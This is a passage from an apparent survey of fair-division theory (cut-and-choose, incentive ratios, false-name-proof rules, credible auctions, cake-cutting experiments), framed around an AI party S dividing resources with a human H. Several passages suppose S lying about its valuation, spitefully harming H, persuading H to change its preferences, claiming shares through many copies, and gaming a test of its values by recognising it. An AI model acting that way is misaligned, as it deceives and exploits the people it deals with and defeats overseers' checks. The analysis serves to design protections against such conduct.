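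Arribillaga and Bonifacio reach a more restrictive result for a single divisible good with identical units, where each party has a favourite amount. Any two-party rule that is efficient, non-obviously manipulable and based only on the favourite amounts always gives one party its favourite, whatever the other wants.

They avoid this by weakening efficiency to unanimity, which requires the rule to give everyone their favourite amount if these amounts add up exactly to the total. They also require the rule to give an equal share to any party whose favourite amount is an equal share. With two parties, the resulting rule gives both their favourite amounts if these add up to the total, and otherwise divides the good equally.

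Suppose the good is 100 hours of computing time, of which H wants 30 and S wants 80. If both report honestly, each gets 50. If S knows what H wants, it can claim to want 70 and get 70, which leaves H the 30 it wanted and makes both better off. Under this rule an honest H always gets either the amount it wants or an equal split, so S's knowledge can't make H worse off than an equal split would.

### Honesty that pays on average

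A rule is Bayesian truthful if each party gets its highest expected payoff by being honest, provided the others are honest and the party's beliefs about them match a stated probability distribution. A lie may still help against some opponents, as long as it doesn't help on average.

Suppose, for example, that S and H divide three indivisible goods by turn-taking. Each submits a ranking, and the rule gives S its highest-ranked good, then H its highest-ranked remaining good, then S the last one.

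| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to S | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Worth to H | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If S considers all rankings by H equally likely, it expects 0.75 from taking A first, 0.70 from taking B and 0.55 from taking C. Honesty is best because H is equally likely to take either of the remaining goods next. But if S knows H's ranking, it knows H will not take A while C is available. S then takes B first, H takes C, and S gets A last. This raises S's payoff from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers H's from 0.5 to 0.4.

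*Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser, 2026) mentions Bayesian designs among the responses to the impossibility results for indivisible goods. For cakes, Bu and colleagues see no natural way to choose a probability distribution over valuations. Even with one, an honest cut in cut-and-choose would rarely maximize S's expected payoff. It does so only if S thinks H's midpoint is equally likely to be on either side of S's own. Otherwise S can gain in expectation by moving the cut slightly towards the side where H's midpoint is more likely to be.

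To design the procedure around S's beliefs about H, a designer would have to know those beliefs as well as S does. S might have formed them from years of H's messages and purchases.

### Lies that are hard to find

*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a rule that is close to truthful may be enough, partly because a party's best lie seems hard to compute and depends on information about others that is hard to get. This is offered as an impression about various rules, not a theorem. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) similarly argues that people may not bother to lie if working out how takes more effort than the gain is worth.

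Envy-cycle elimination, a standard procedure for indivisible goods, shows how complicated lying can become. The procedure hands out one good at a time, always to a party that nobody envies according to the reported valuations. When parties envy one another in a circle, each takes the next party's bundle. A false valuation can create or remove reported envy, changing who receives the next good and how later goods are allocated.

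The gains from lying can be large despite this complexity. Amanatidis and colleagues cite a proof by Tao and Yang that, in two natural versions of the procedure, a liar can multiply its payoff by an arbitrarily large factor.

Computational hardness also does little to stop S when the problem is small. Under Adjusted Winner with two flavours, S can try all 101 ways of dividing 100 points between them and choose the best. Proofs that a problem is computationally hard usually concern the worst cases as the number of goods grows, and S needs only a good lie, not the best one. If a rule were too hard for S to manipulate, H could not work out its own best reply either, and would have to rely entirely on the rule's guarantee.

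### A cap on what lying can earn

A limit on the gain from lying can hold even if S knows everything about H and has unlimited computing power. The incentive ratio of a rule is the largest factor by which any party can multiply its payoff by lying:

$$\gamma=\sup\frac{V_i(M_i(f_i',f_{-i}))}{V_i(M_i(f_i,f_{-i}))}$$

Here $f_{-i}$ stands for the others' reports, and the supremum covers all valuations and all lies. A truthful rule has a ratio of 1.

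Bei and colleagues prove that the maximum Nash welfare rule, which maximises the product of the reported payoffs, has an incentive ratio of 2 on cakes with stretches of constant density. Suppose a lie gets a party the piece $L$. Some parts of $L$ may have a share of $L$'s reported value that is more than twice their share of its true value. Because the reported shares add up to at most 1, these parts hold less than half of $L$'s true value. If we remove them from the cake, and trim $L$ further until exactly half its true value remains, an honest report on this smaller cake would get the party at least what remains of $L$. Under the Nash rule, putting the removed cake back never lowers anyone's payoff, so an honest report on the full cake gets the party at least half as much as the lie.

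This result is strong with many parties but adds nothing with two. Under any proportional rule an honest party already gets at least 0.5, and nobody can get more than 1, so lying can at most double a party's payoff. Bei and colleagues' lower bound is $2-1/n$, so with two parties the Nash rule's ratio is at least 3/2. In their example, scaled to two parties, S values the three thirds of a cake at 2/3, 1/3 and 0, while H values them at 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If both report honestly, S gets the first third and H gets the other two. If S claims that the first third is worth almost nothing to it and the other two are worth the same, it can get nearly all of the first two thirds. This raises S's payoff from 2/3 to almost 1 and lowers H's from 1 to about 1/2.

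On the chocolate and vanilla cake, the Nash rule gives each party 0.7 when both are honest. S can't get more than 0.786 against an honest H, so lying can increase its value by a factor of at most 1.12. S can nearly reach this limit by claiming to value the chocolate at 0.69. The rule then gives S all the vanilla and 27.5% of the chocolate, worth 0.783 to S, and leaves H with 0.507.

For two parties, Bei and colleagues give an envy-free rule with a ratio of only 4/3. The rule finds each party's midpoint, then gives the left party everything to the left of both midpoints and the right party everything to the right of both. Each party then has at least half by its own valuation, and the strip between the midpoints is left to share. The rule finds the point where each party would halve the strip, and cuts at the left party's point. The left party gets the left part of the strip if its point comes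 first, and the right part if it comes second.

If the strip is worth $s$ to a party, an honest report gets it at least $1/2+s/2$. A liar can't take anything on the far side of the other party's midpoint, so it gets at most $1/2+s$. Since $s$ is at most 1/2, the ratio is at most

$$\frac{1/2+s}{1/2+s/2}\le\frac43$$

On the running cake, the rule cuts at 0.459 when both are honest.

| Rule | H and S if both are honest | H and S after S's best lie, at the limit | S multiplies its payoff by |
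|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, S cuts | 0.786 and 0.500 | 0.500 and 0.786 | 1.57 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 0.700 and 0.700 | 0.500 and 0.786 | 1.12 |
| Bei and colleagues' two-party rule | 0.643 and 0.724 | 0.500 and 0.786 | 1.08 |

A low incentive ratio limits what S gains by lying, but not what H loses. Under the Nash rule, S gains 0.086 and H loses 0.2. In each row, H ends up with 0.5 if S lies. The low ratio helps H only if S decides that such a small gain isn't worth the trouble.

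Aziz and colleagues find the same pattern of frequent but small gains in a related problem, in which voters approve projects and a rule divides a budget among them. The Nash rule again has a ratio of 2. In their simulations, some voter could nearly always gain by lying under that rule, but never by much. Two other rules allowed much larger gains, even though both satisfy weakened forms of truthfulness. People who must spend time learning others' preferences may well decide that a small gain isn't worth the effort. But S already has a model of H, and working out the lie takes it almost no computation.

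A rule can remove the remaining gain from lying by discarding some of the cake. Bei and colleagues describe a family of rules between the Nash rule and partial allocation. If partial allocation would let a party keep a fraction $f$ of its Nash share, these rules let it keep $f^c$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The incentive ratio is at most $2^{1-c}$, and everyone keeps at least $e^{-c}$ of what the Nash rule would give them.

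With the two flavours as fixed goods and $c=3/7$, S cannot gain by lying on the running cake. Each party keeps about 86% of its share and gets 0.60, more than the 0.49 under partial allocation and more than the 0.5 that H gets from an informed cutter. But H's guarantee falls to $0.5^{10/7}$, about 0.37, which is what H would get if S had the same tastes. The right value of $c$ also depends on both parties' tastes, so a designer would have to know them in advance.

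On a general cake, S could also lie about where its tastes change. Suppose S wants only the second quarter of the cake, H values all of it evenly, and partial allocation discards from the left of each stretch. If S is honest, it keeps three quarters of what it wants. If it claims the whole left half, the rule discards the first quarter, which S didn't want, and S keeps all of the second. To prevent this, Bei and colleagues discard parts at random, which makes honesty best on average as long as S can't predict the draw.

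### When both sides play strategically

Some researchers accept that parties will lie, then ask whether the result is still fair. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's report is its best reply to the other's.

Bu and colleagues show that requiring honest reports to form an equilibrium for all valuations is the same as requiring full truthfulness. Any false report H might make would be the honest report of someone with different valuations, so if honesty is S's best reply to every honest opponent, it is S's best reply to whatever H reports.

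The alternative is to study equilibria in which the parties lie. For turn-taking, Amanatidis and colleagues report that equilibria always exist and that the resulting divisions are at least approximately fair by the parties' true valuations. But some versions of envy-cycle elimination may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, that is, without randomising, even with two parties and no more than four goods.

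When two parties have additive valuations, a party that plays a best reply gets a division that is EF1 by its true valuation in three of the four versions studied, whether the other party is honest, strategic or confused. The party playing a best reply also gets at least half its maximin share in every version, and two thirds in the versions where each party chooses its own goods. With three parties, some versions guarantee only a much weaker, approximate form of EF1, and with four or more, a best reply can leave a party without even that guarantee.

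These guarantees therefore protect only a party that finds its best reply, whether or not the other side does. S can do this, but H may not be able to. Envy-cycle elimination is EF1 with respect to the reported values, so an honest H is protected without any strategy. With two parties, H values its own bundle at least as much as S's bundle minus some good $g$, so H gets at least half the value of all the goods except $g$. However H splits the goods into two piles, one pile lacks $g$, so H's maximin share can't exceed the value of all the goods except $g$. H therefore gets at least half its maximin share. H may lose this protection if it tries to be strategic and makes a mistake.

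A fair equilibrium can still give S nearly everything it wants. In the turn-taking example with three goods, S's false ranking and H's honest one form an equilibrium in which S gets 0.9 and H gets 0.4. The division is EF1 because H would no longer envy S if S gave up B.

The example has another equilibrium, in which S is honest and H lies by ranking B first, A second and C last. If S took B, H would take A, so S does better by taking A first. H then gets B, worth 0.5, and S gets 0.6. But H must know what S values to find this lie, and S must expect H to lie this way. If S expects honesty and takes B, H ends up with A, worth 0.1. When only S can reason this way, the first equilibrium is much more likely.

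Bei and colleagues cite a proof that every equilibrium of the Nash rule with fixed divisible goods achieves at least half the best possible Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean of the payoffs. In the running cake example, the best possible is 0.7, so the bound guarantees only 0.35. An equal split of each flavour would give 0.5 without any strategy.

The table sets each of these promises against an S that knows H's valuation and can compute its own best reply.

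| Promise | A rule that has it | Limit on S that it relies on | Does it hold against S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lie assuredly does better | Adjusted Winner | S can't rule out that H shares its tastes | No |
| Risk-averse truthfulness | Cut-and-choose | S doesn't know on which side of a false cut H's midpoint lies | No |
| Non-obvious manipulability | Cut at the rightmost mark | S compares only best and worst cases | The definition holds, but S still profits |
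| Bayesian truthfulness | Turn-taking, all rankings by H equally likely | S knows no more about H than the assumed probabilities | No |
| Hardness of manipulation | Envy-cycle elimination appears hard to manipulate | S has limited computing power | Not in small problems |
| Low incentive ratio | Bei and colleagues' two-party rule | None | Yes, but H can lose more than S gains |
| Fairness for a party that plays a best reply | Envy-cycle elimination with two parties | None, but H must find its own best reply | Yes for S; H does better to rely on the rule's guarantee for honest reports |

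## Advantages that a truthful rule does not remove

Unlike these weaker forms, full truthfulness holds however much S knows or can compute. But it only prevents S from gaining by misreporting its own valuation. S may still be able to hurt H without losing anything, take part under several names, or write and run the rule. H may also misjudge its own tastes, and a truthful rule can only act on what H reports.

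### Harm at no cost

Suppose S values the two flavours equally, at 0.5 each, while H still values the chocolate at 0.7, and they toss a coin for first pick. When S wins, H gets 0.7 if S takes the vanilla and 0.3 if S takes the chocolate. S can lower H's average from 0.7 to 0.5 by taking the chocolate whenever it wins, without losing anything. S doesn't have to lie to do this, because it has no preference between the flavours.

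With the two trays, the same choice lowers H's value from 0.7 to 0.5 but never further. S can hold H to 0.5 under any proportional rule by copying H's report, since two identical reports leave no surplus to share. H's surplus is safe only if S would lose a lot by copying. With its usual taste for vanilla, S loses 0.2 by picking chocolate from its tray, the same amount that H loses.

S might do this because it competes with H elsewhere. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) starts with Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, where the Cellcom group paid 30% more than a rival for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained that the others had chosen to hurt the company. S might also threaten harm to extract a payment. If S is indifferent between the flavours, H would gain from paying anything worth less than 0.2 to make S pick vanilla. A truthful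 rule doesn't prevent such side deals.

Good information about a rival's bid makes it safer to drive up the rival's price out of spite. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and honest bidding is always best for a bidder who cares only about its own payoff. Suppose H values the item at 10 and bids 10, while S values it at 6. If S bids 9.9 instead of 6, H pays 9.9 and S still pays nothing. If S misjudges H and bids 11, S wins and pays 10 for something worth 6 to it.

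Aradhye and colleagues look for auctions in which nobody can gain by lying, and nobody can hurt a rival by lying without also hurting themselves. They prove that the only such auctions are those in which the seller offers the item to the bidders one at a time, in a fixed order and at prices set in advance, until one accepts. If the auction must also treat all bidders alike, or must never sell to a bidder who values the item less than another does, then the seller can never sell the item.

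The theorem concerns a single item sold for money, so it doesn't settle what is possible with a cake. Giving each party half of each flavour is also immune, because S's report doesn't affect H's share, but it leaves H with no surplus for S to threaten.

### One party under several names

False identities can threaten H's guaranteed share as well as its surplus. *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting* (Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a research institute that shares out computing time between 9am and 5pm. A group with a deadline asks colleagues in other groups, who don't need the time, to apply too and hand over their slots.

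A rule is false-name-proof if a party always does best by reporting honestly under a single name. No proportional rule is false-name-proof, even if it uses randomness. If two parties with identical tastes share the cake, each gets 1/2. If one of them adds a false name with the same tastes, the rule must give each of the three names 1/3, so that party gets 2/3. When S's own names are enough to dilute H's share, S can do this without knowing anything about H. With nine names, S reduces H's guaranteed share to 1/10.

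Tsuruta and colleagues also prove that no false-name-proof rule can be both envy-free and Pareto efficient. They propose a rule for parties who each want only some parts of the cake and value those parts evenly. If $t$ names claim a stretch of cake, the rule cuts it into $2^{t-1}$ equal slices, gives one to each name at random, and throws the rest away. A cheat who adds a second name gets two slices instead of one, but each is half as long, so the cheat gains nothing.

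The waste grows quickly with the number of parties. If ten parties all want the whole cake, the rule hands out less than 2% of it. Tsuruta and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof and envy-free rule can hand out a larger share in the worst case.

They get better results by assuming that a party can collect a piece under only one of its names, for example because it has to appear in person. The rule can then divide each stretch equally among those who claim it. The table compares the rules when S and H both want the whole cake.

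| Names S uses | Equal shares, S collects under every name: H / S | Rule that discards cake: H / S | Equal shares, S collects under one name: H / S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 / 0.667 | 0.250 / 0.500 | 0.333 / 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.250 / 0.750 | 0.125 / 0.375 | 0.250 / 0.250 |

Under the rule that discards cake, S can use a second name to halve what H gets without getting any less itself. False-name-proofness prevents S from gaining by using extra names, but a spiteful S can still use them to harm H. If S can collect only once, each extra name reduces S's share by as much as H's.

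*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) also uses a rule that shrinks the cake as more names arrive, and gives an upper limit on the total value such rules can achieve. Letting parties choose in the order they logged in is false-name-proof and wastes nothing. But the first party takes everything it wants, and a fast S would probably be first.

In a deal between one person and one AI system, H can insist from the start on dividing the resource into two shares. The problem is harder when many people and systems share a resource. Developers can run many copies of the same AI system, and each copy could claim its own share. H's share would then depend on whether those copies count as one party or several, which the theory of cake cutting does not settle.

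### Writing the rule and running it

If S writes the rule and knows H's tastes, it can decree that H gets everything left of 0.36 and S gets the rest. This rule is truthful because it ignores all reports, and it gives H just over half by H's own valuation. But S gets almost exactly what it would get as an informed cutter.

Before a truthful rule can divide fixed goods, someone must decide what counts as a good and how the goods are bundled. Whoever decides this is in effect the cutter in cut-and-choose. H is safer if a neutral party makes these choices before S knows whom it will face.

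Even a well-written rule needs someone to carry it out. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can cheat as long as everything a bidder sees has an innocent explanation. If someone wins a second-price auction with a bid of \$100 and the auctioneer asks for \$99, the winner can't tell whether anyone really bid \$99. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

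An auction is credible if the auctioneer does best by following its rules. Akbarpour and Li consider auctions that maximise expected revenue when only the winner pays and the bidders' private values are independent draws from the same distribution. They prove that no such auction can be sealed-bid, strategyproof and credible at once. An ascending auction is strategyproof and credible, but it takes many rounds. If the auctioneer invented a bid to push up the price, the last real bidder might drop out.

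These theorems don't carry over directly to cake-cutting, but examples of cheating with an innocent explanation are easy to find there too. Suppose both parties value the chocolate at 0.7, and S tosses the coin out of H's sight. If S lets H win only 40 of 100 tosses, H averages 0.46 instead of 0.50. A fair coin would give H 40 wins or fewer about 3% of the time. Under partial allocation on the running cake, S could secretly keep the 30% of the whole cake that it should discard. S would then have 0.79, while H would still have 0.49.

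Akbarpour and Li note that the problem disappears if everyone announces their bids publicly and at the same time. Cryptography can achieve much the same thing remotely. Bidders publish sealed commitments to their bids and open them in a second round, which limits the auctioneer's ability to invent bids in response to the real ones. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Chitra and co-authors showed that one such scheme works with any public broadcast channel.

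H and S can toss a coin in a similar way. Each seals a 0 or a 1, both open their choices, and the outcome depends on whether the sum is odd or even. If H picks truly at random, S can't bias the result, as long as S can't quit after seeing H's number.

The party in charge may also gain an advantage from private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that a seller with private information can profit by adjusting the reserve price as bids come in, even though each bidder sees what looks like an ordinary sealed-bid auction. S is in a similar position if it both runs a division and takes part in it, because its own valuation is private.

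H may not be able to tell whether the rule is truthful. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, point out that checking an arbitrary rule for truthfulness is typically extremely hard and may be impossible for any algorithm. They therefore restrict how designers may write rules. Their test case is placing a facility, such as a bus stop, on a street where everyone reports a location and wants it nearby.

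Each rule takes the form of a decision tree. Every branching point compares two reported locations, and every endpoint places the stop at a weighted average of the reports. For each person and each pair of endpoints, a linear program checks whether the person could bring the stop closer to themselves with a lie that moves the outcome from one endpoint to the other. The checks take time polynomial in the number of people and the size of the tree.

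Large trees still take too long to check, and small ones may give worse results. An unrestricted truthful rule can minimise the total distance people travel. With $n$ people, a deterministic tree of polynomial size can make that total larger than the minimum by a factor of order $n/\log n$, though randomised trees can come arbitrarily close to the minimum.

*Computer-aided verification for mechanism design* addresses a related worry, that people who aren't convinced by a proof of truthfulness may strategise unpredictably. Brânzei and Procaccia raise the opposite possibility, that people might be honest under a manipulable rule because someone told them it was truthful. If S told H this about Adjusted Winner and H believed it, S could take most of the surplus. A check for truthfulness would show that S's claim was false, but S's decree at 0.36 would pass the check.

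### When H misjudges its own tastes

A person may not know exactly what a resource is worth to them, especially one they have never used. Under a proportional rule, if H's estimate of any piece's value is off by at most $e$, an honest report still gets H a share truly worth at least $0.5-e$ to it. In the running example, the chocolate part of the cake is really worth 0.7 to H. The table shows the least H can get if it does what it believes is best.

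| Rule | H thinks the chocolate is worth 0.8 | H thinks the chocolate is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each flavour to each party | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One pick each from two trays | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Cut-and-choose, in either role | 0.438 | 0.250 |

With the trays, H needs to know only which flavour it prefers, so overestimating the chocolate does no harm. In cut-and-choose, H needs a more accurate estimate when the two pieces are close in value. If H overestimates the chocolate at 0.8, it puts its midpoint at 0.3125. An S that knows this can cut just to the right of that point and get 0.812, more than its Stackelberg value against an H that knows its own tastes. H then takes the left piece, which is worth only 0.438 by H's true tastes. S therefore benefits from modelling H's mistakes as well as its tastes.

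*Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for indivisible goods. The algorithm receives only estimates of what each good is worth to each party, but the paper measures envy by the true values. If each estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the errors on $m$ goods can shift H's comparison between two bundles by up to $m\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 for 20 goods and errors of up to 0.01.

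They prove that for the worst-case true values and bounded errors, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee less envy than Round-Robin, which is turn-taking based on the estimated values. This worst case includes any errors within $\varepsilon$ that S might choose to exploit. When values and errors are random instead, giving each good to whoever has the highest estimate is envy-free with high probability, under mild conditions on how the values vary.

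H doesn't have to supply numbers either. Dang and colleagues show how to estimate values from comparisons between goods, using a standard statistical model in which people usually, but not always, pick the good they value more. They then pass the estimates to Round-Robin.

S may also try to change what H believes it wants. Experiments on AI persuasion make this risk hard to dismiss. Suppose both parties really value the chocolate at 0.7. With the two trays, both pick chocolate and each gets 0.5. If S first convinces H that it prefers vanilla, S gets 0.7 and H gets 0.3. The rule is still truthful, because S gains by changing H's report rather than by misreporting its own tastes.

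### Checking what S wants

If H could verify S's valuation, H would have less need for a truthful rule. The simple midpoint rule, for example, would then work well for both sides. Researchers have studied how much checking it takes to keep reports honest, but they assume that some check exists.

A check that catches only large lies may not make a rule truthful. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, prove that for voting and for a broad class of problems with payments, ruling out all but small lies makes no additional outcomes achievable through honest reporting. But small lies may do less damage. Suppose a check under the midpoint rule catches any report more than 0.05 away from S's true midpoint. S can then move the cut to 0.475 by reporting 0.593 instead of 0.643. S gains 0.015 and H loses 0.035, far less than the 0.198 H loses without a check.

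Caragiannis and colleagues show that random checks, combined with large enough payments, can make honesty worthwhile under any rule, as long as every lie has some chance of detection, however small. A liar who is caught loses the payment. Without money, H can threaten S only with the loss of its share.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how many checks such limited penalties require. In their example, students report their own exam scores and the teacher can retest some of them. Let $T$ be what honesty earns, $L$ what a successful lie earns, and $\xi$ the largest fine beyond losing the reward. Lying doesn't pay if the chance of a check is at least

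$$q=\frac{L-T}{L+\xi}$$

Under the midpoint rule, S gets 0.7 by being honest and about 0.785 with its best lie. If the only penalty is that S loses its whole share, checking about 11% of the time is enough to deter the lie. In the exam example, a student who deserves zero has nothing to lose by lying. Meir and colleagues prove that if such students exist and there are no fines, the teacher must retest everyone to give each student exactly the right grade. S is easier to deter because it gets at least half the cake by being honest.

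Lies that can never benefit the liar don't need to be checked. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2018) call these lies harmless in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*. If everyone knows that H's midpoint is to the left of S's, only reports that place S's midpoint too far left need checking. If H's midpoint could be anywhere, S might gain from a lie in either direction, so no lie is harmless.

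With many parties, the checker can also verify only the few whose reports determine the outcome. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) describes a facility that should stand halfway between the two outermost people. The checker needs to verify only those two addresses, ignore any that are false, and repeat the check with whoever is then outermost. This doesn't reduce the checking needed in a division between S and H, because S's report always affects the outcome.

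Someone can confirm an address by sending a letter, or a score by repeating the exam, but it is much less clear how to confirm what an AI system values. In Greenblatt and Fish's experiment, even offering Claude 3 Opus money directly didn't show what the money was worth to it.

An imperfect test could still help. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, model a principal who hears an agent's claim and then chooses a test that the agent may pass or fail. As the available tests improve, the most the principal can get rises gradually from what it could get without verification to the entire surplus.

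One could test an AI system by running copies of it on many invented division problems and checking whether their choices fit the valuation it reports. Nobody could test a person so thoroughly. But it is only a conjecture that this would reveal the true valuation of a strategic S, and a copy that recognised the test could choose as if a false report were true.

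## Experiments and practice with cut-and-choose among people

The calculations so far assume that a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes will find the best cut, but people often don't, even when they're given all the information they need. Most of the evidence comes from *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, in which Maria Kyropoulou, Josué Ortega and Erel Segal-Halevi tested the standard procedures on students in two laboratory experiments.

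### Seven rounds with the same cake

The cake was a line of 600 pixels on a screen. Each subject wanted 120 of the pixels, which were shown in green and worth one point each. At the University of Essex, 133 subjects divided cakes with computer programs that always played honestly, but the subjects were not told that their opponents were programs. In Mannheim and Heidelberg, another 114 subjects divided the same cakes with each other.

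Subjects divided each cake seven times with the same opponents and earned money for points. In the first five rounds, they could learn about their opponents' tastes only from what happened. In the last two, the screen showed those tastes. The instructions explained the safe cut and said that a different cut might bring more or fewer points.

The two-party procedures included cut-and-choose and the midpoint rule, which cuts halfway between two reported midpoints. The experiments also covered four procedures for larger groups:

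- Moving knife: everyone marks off a fair share from the left, and whoever marks furthest left takes that piece and leaves.
- Last diminisher: one person marks off a piece, the others may trim it in turn, and the last to trim it takes it.
- Even–Paz: the median mark splits both the cake and the group in two, and each half then divides its own part.
- Selfridge–Conway: for three people, one cuts three pieces, the second trims the best of them, the third chooses first, and the trimmings go through a separate division.

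Of these four, only Selfridge–Conway is envy-free when everyone is honest. The others are proportional.

Subjects departed from the honest cut or choice at least 40% of the time under every procedure, and up to 85% of the time under some. Honest play was consistently more common than manipulation only under Selfridge–Conway. It was 17 percentage points more common under that procedure than under the other three-party procedures in the first experiment, and 29 points more common in the second. The odds of honest play fell by about 10% a round against the programs and 7% a round against people.

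The table shows average points for honest and strategic subjects in the first experiment, and the proportion of cases in each experiment that ended in envy. The guaranteed share is 60 points with two parties, 40 with three and 30 with four.

| Procedure | Parties | Honest, average points | Strategic, average points | Envy, against programs | Envy, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | 2 | 60 | 86 | 7% | 4% |
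| Midpoint rule | 2 | 90 | 80 | 18% | 24% |
| Moving knife | 2 | – | – | – | 12% |
| Moving knife | 3 | 40 | 52 | 64% | 24% |
| Last diminisher | 3 | 40 | 42 | 49% | 19% |
| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | 40 | 49 | 29% | 16% |
| Moving knife | 4 | 30 | 19 | 77% | – |
| Last diminisher | 4 | 30 | 45 | 55% | – |
| Even–Paz | 4 | 32 | 22 | 93% | – |

With two parties, envy means that someone got less than half, which was rare under cut-and-choose. Even if choosers made all the mistakes behind the 4% in the second experiment, they still took the better piece more than nine times in ten. A person in H's position can evidently use the chooser's safe strategy, at least when a screen shows what each part is worth.

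With three or more parties, someone can do well and still envy another party. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* gives an example in which one party manipulates the Selfridge–Conway procedure and raises its share from 1/3 to 4/9, but envies another party's share, which it values at 5/9.

However, many subjects who tried to manipulate the procedure got less than their guaranteed share. Against the programs, this happened in 19% of manipulations with two parties, 32% with three and 56% with four. Against people, it happened in 19% with two parties and 12% with three, even though the instructions had told these subjects exactly how to secure their share.

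Subjects also noticed the difference in envy. According to the 2019 draft of *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, over 80% of them rated the envy-free procedures as fair, but less than 50% did so for the others. The final version leaves these answers out of the analysis because subjects may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. In the first experiment, subjects saw Selfridge–Conway under the name "Super Fair".

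### Knowing the other side's tastes and still cutting badly

In the cut-and-choose game against the program, an honest cut earned the subject 60 points. Most of the cake's value was at the right-hand end for the program and at the left-hand end for the subject. The published valuations imply that a cut anywhere from pixel 430 to pixel 479 would have given the subject all 120 points.

Subjects averaged 68 points in the first round and 82 in the fifth. By the seventh, after the screen had shown them the program's tastes twice, they averaged 89. They were collecting 29 of the 60 extra points available to a cutter who knew those tastes. A cutter using the halving search for a midpoint would have reached about 116 points by the fifth round, before seeing the program's tastes.

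Some of the mistakes were elementary. For example, a subject who had cut at pixel 300 and seen the chooser take the right-hand piece might next cut at 250, which could only leave the subject with a smaller left-hand piece. In the first experiment, 76% of cutters made at least one cut that an earlier choice had shown to be no better than another, and 62% made more than one. In the second experiment, the figures were 70% and 47%.

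These figures slightly overstate the harm, because four fifths of the cake was worthless to each subject, so subjects lost nothing by some of their bad cuts. But the cuts couldn't have been useful experiments, since the subject already had enough information to predict the chooser's response.

Subjects did even worse with the midpoint rule. Honest play, which the instructions advised, earned 90 points against the program. The program's mark was at pixel 220 and the subject's true midpoint was at pixel 300, so a subject who marked just to the right of 220 would have received all 120 points. Subjects averaged 91 in both the fifth and seventh rounds, about the same as honest play, so seeing the program's tastes did not help them.

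*Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* attributes many such errors to habit. Subjects who had done well by cutting a little further to the right kept doing so under procedures where they should have moved left. In the first experiment, all subjects used the midpoint rule immediately after cut-and-choose, where cutting further right had been profitable.

When two people used the midpoint rule with each other, honest marks would have earned them an average of 80 points each. They averaged 71 before seeing each other's tastes and 68 afterwards. The drop from 71 to 68 may be due to chance, but both averages are well below 80. Each person tried to take surplus from the other, which reduced their combined total.

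Knowing a chooser's tastes therefore helps most people much less than the theory of a single division suggests. They have to work out where the chooser will switch from one piece to the other, and then apply that to the particular rule being used. The experiments can't fully separate these two difficulties, since some of the improvement over the rounds may have come from understanding the procedure better.

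An opponent's poor arithmetic gives a weaker party some protection, but counting on this against S would be unwise. In the cut-and-choose game, S would have taken all 120 points once it knew the program's midpoint. The program would still have received its guaranteed share, with between 61 and 90 of its own 120 points.

### Comparisons with more elaborate rules

Earlier experiments used indivisible goods or money. According to the review in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Schneider and Krämer (2004) compared divide-and-choose with two more sophisticated rules that compensate people in cash for goods they don't get. The sophisticated rules gave fairer and more efficient results when participants followed the instructions truthfully, but this advantage largely disappeared when participants could deviate.

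Daniel and Parco (2005) tested Adjusted Winner, a points-based procedure. Subjects manipulated it, but the outcomes were much more efficient than in simple auction-style bargaining, where many pairs failed to reach a deal that would have benefited both. A structured rule can apparently help people reach an agreement even when they try to outwit each other.

Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin found in 2011 that simple procedures such as taking turns produced fairer divisions than rules that had been proven fair. In earlier work, they had blamed the disappointing results of such rules on proofs that ignore how people's tastes change from one occasion to the next and how the value people put on a bundle differs from the sum of the values of its parts. The guarantee of 0.5 for an honest H assumes that tastes stay fixed and that the values of the parts add up to the value of the bundle.

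Crawford's proposals for limiting the divider's advantage did better in the laboratory. Bassi (2006) tested them on dividing homogeneous resources and found that they led even selfish players to act fairly.

### Naming a price for a business

The Texas Shootout, in which one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price, is probably the most familiar form of cut-and-choose in business. It differs from cutting a cake in what the parties may know about each other, and this changes who has the advantage.

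If each partner's value for the business is private, dividing the business resembles dividing a cake. *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty* (Bauch and Riedel, 2022) summarises the standard result for partners who can only assign probabilities to each other's values. The partner naming the price shifts it from half their own value towards half the median value they expect the other to have. The chooser always expects to do better than a price-namer with the same value. For instance, if values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a partner with a value of 0.5 expects 0.25 from naming the price and about 0.31 from choosing.

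Bauch and Riedel then consider a price-namer who is unsure of the probabilities themselves. A cautious price-namer names half their own value for a wider range of values. With enough uncertainty, the two roles become equally attractive.

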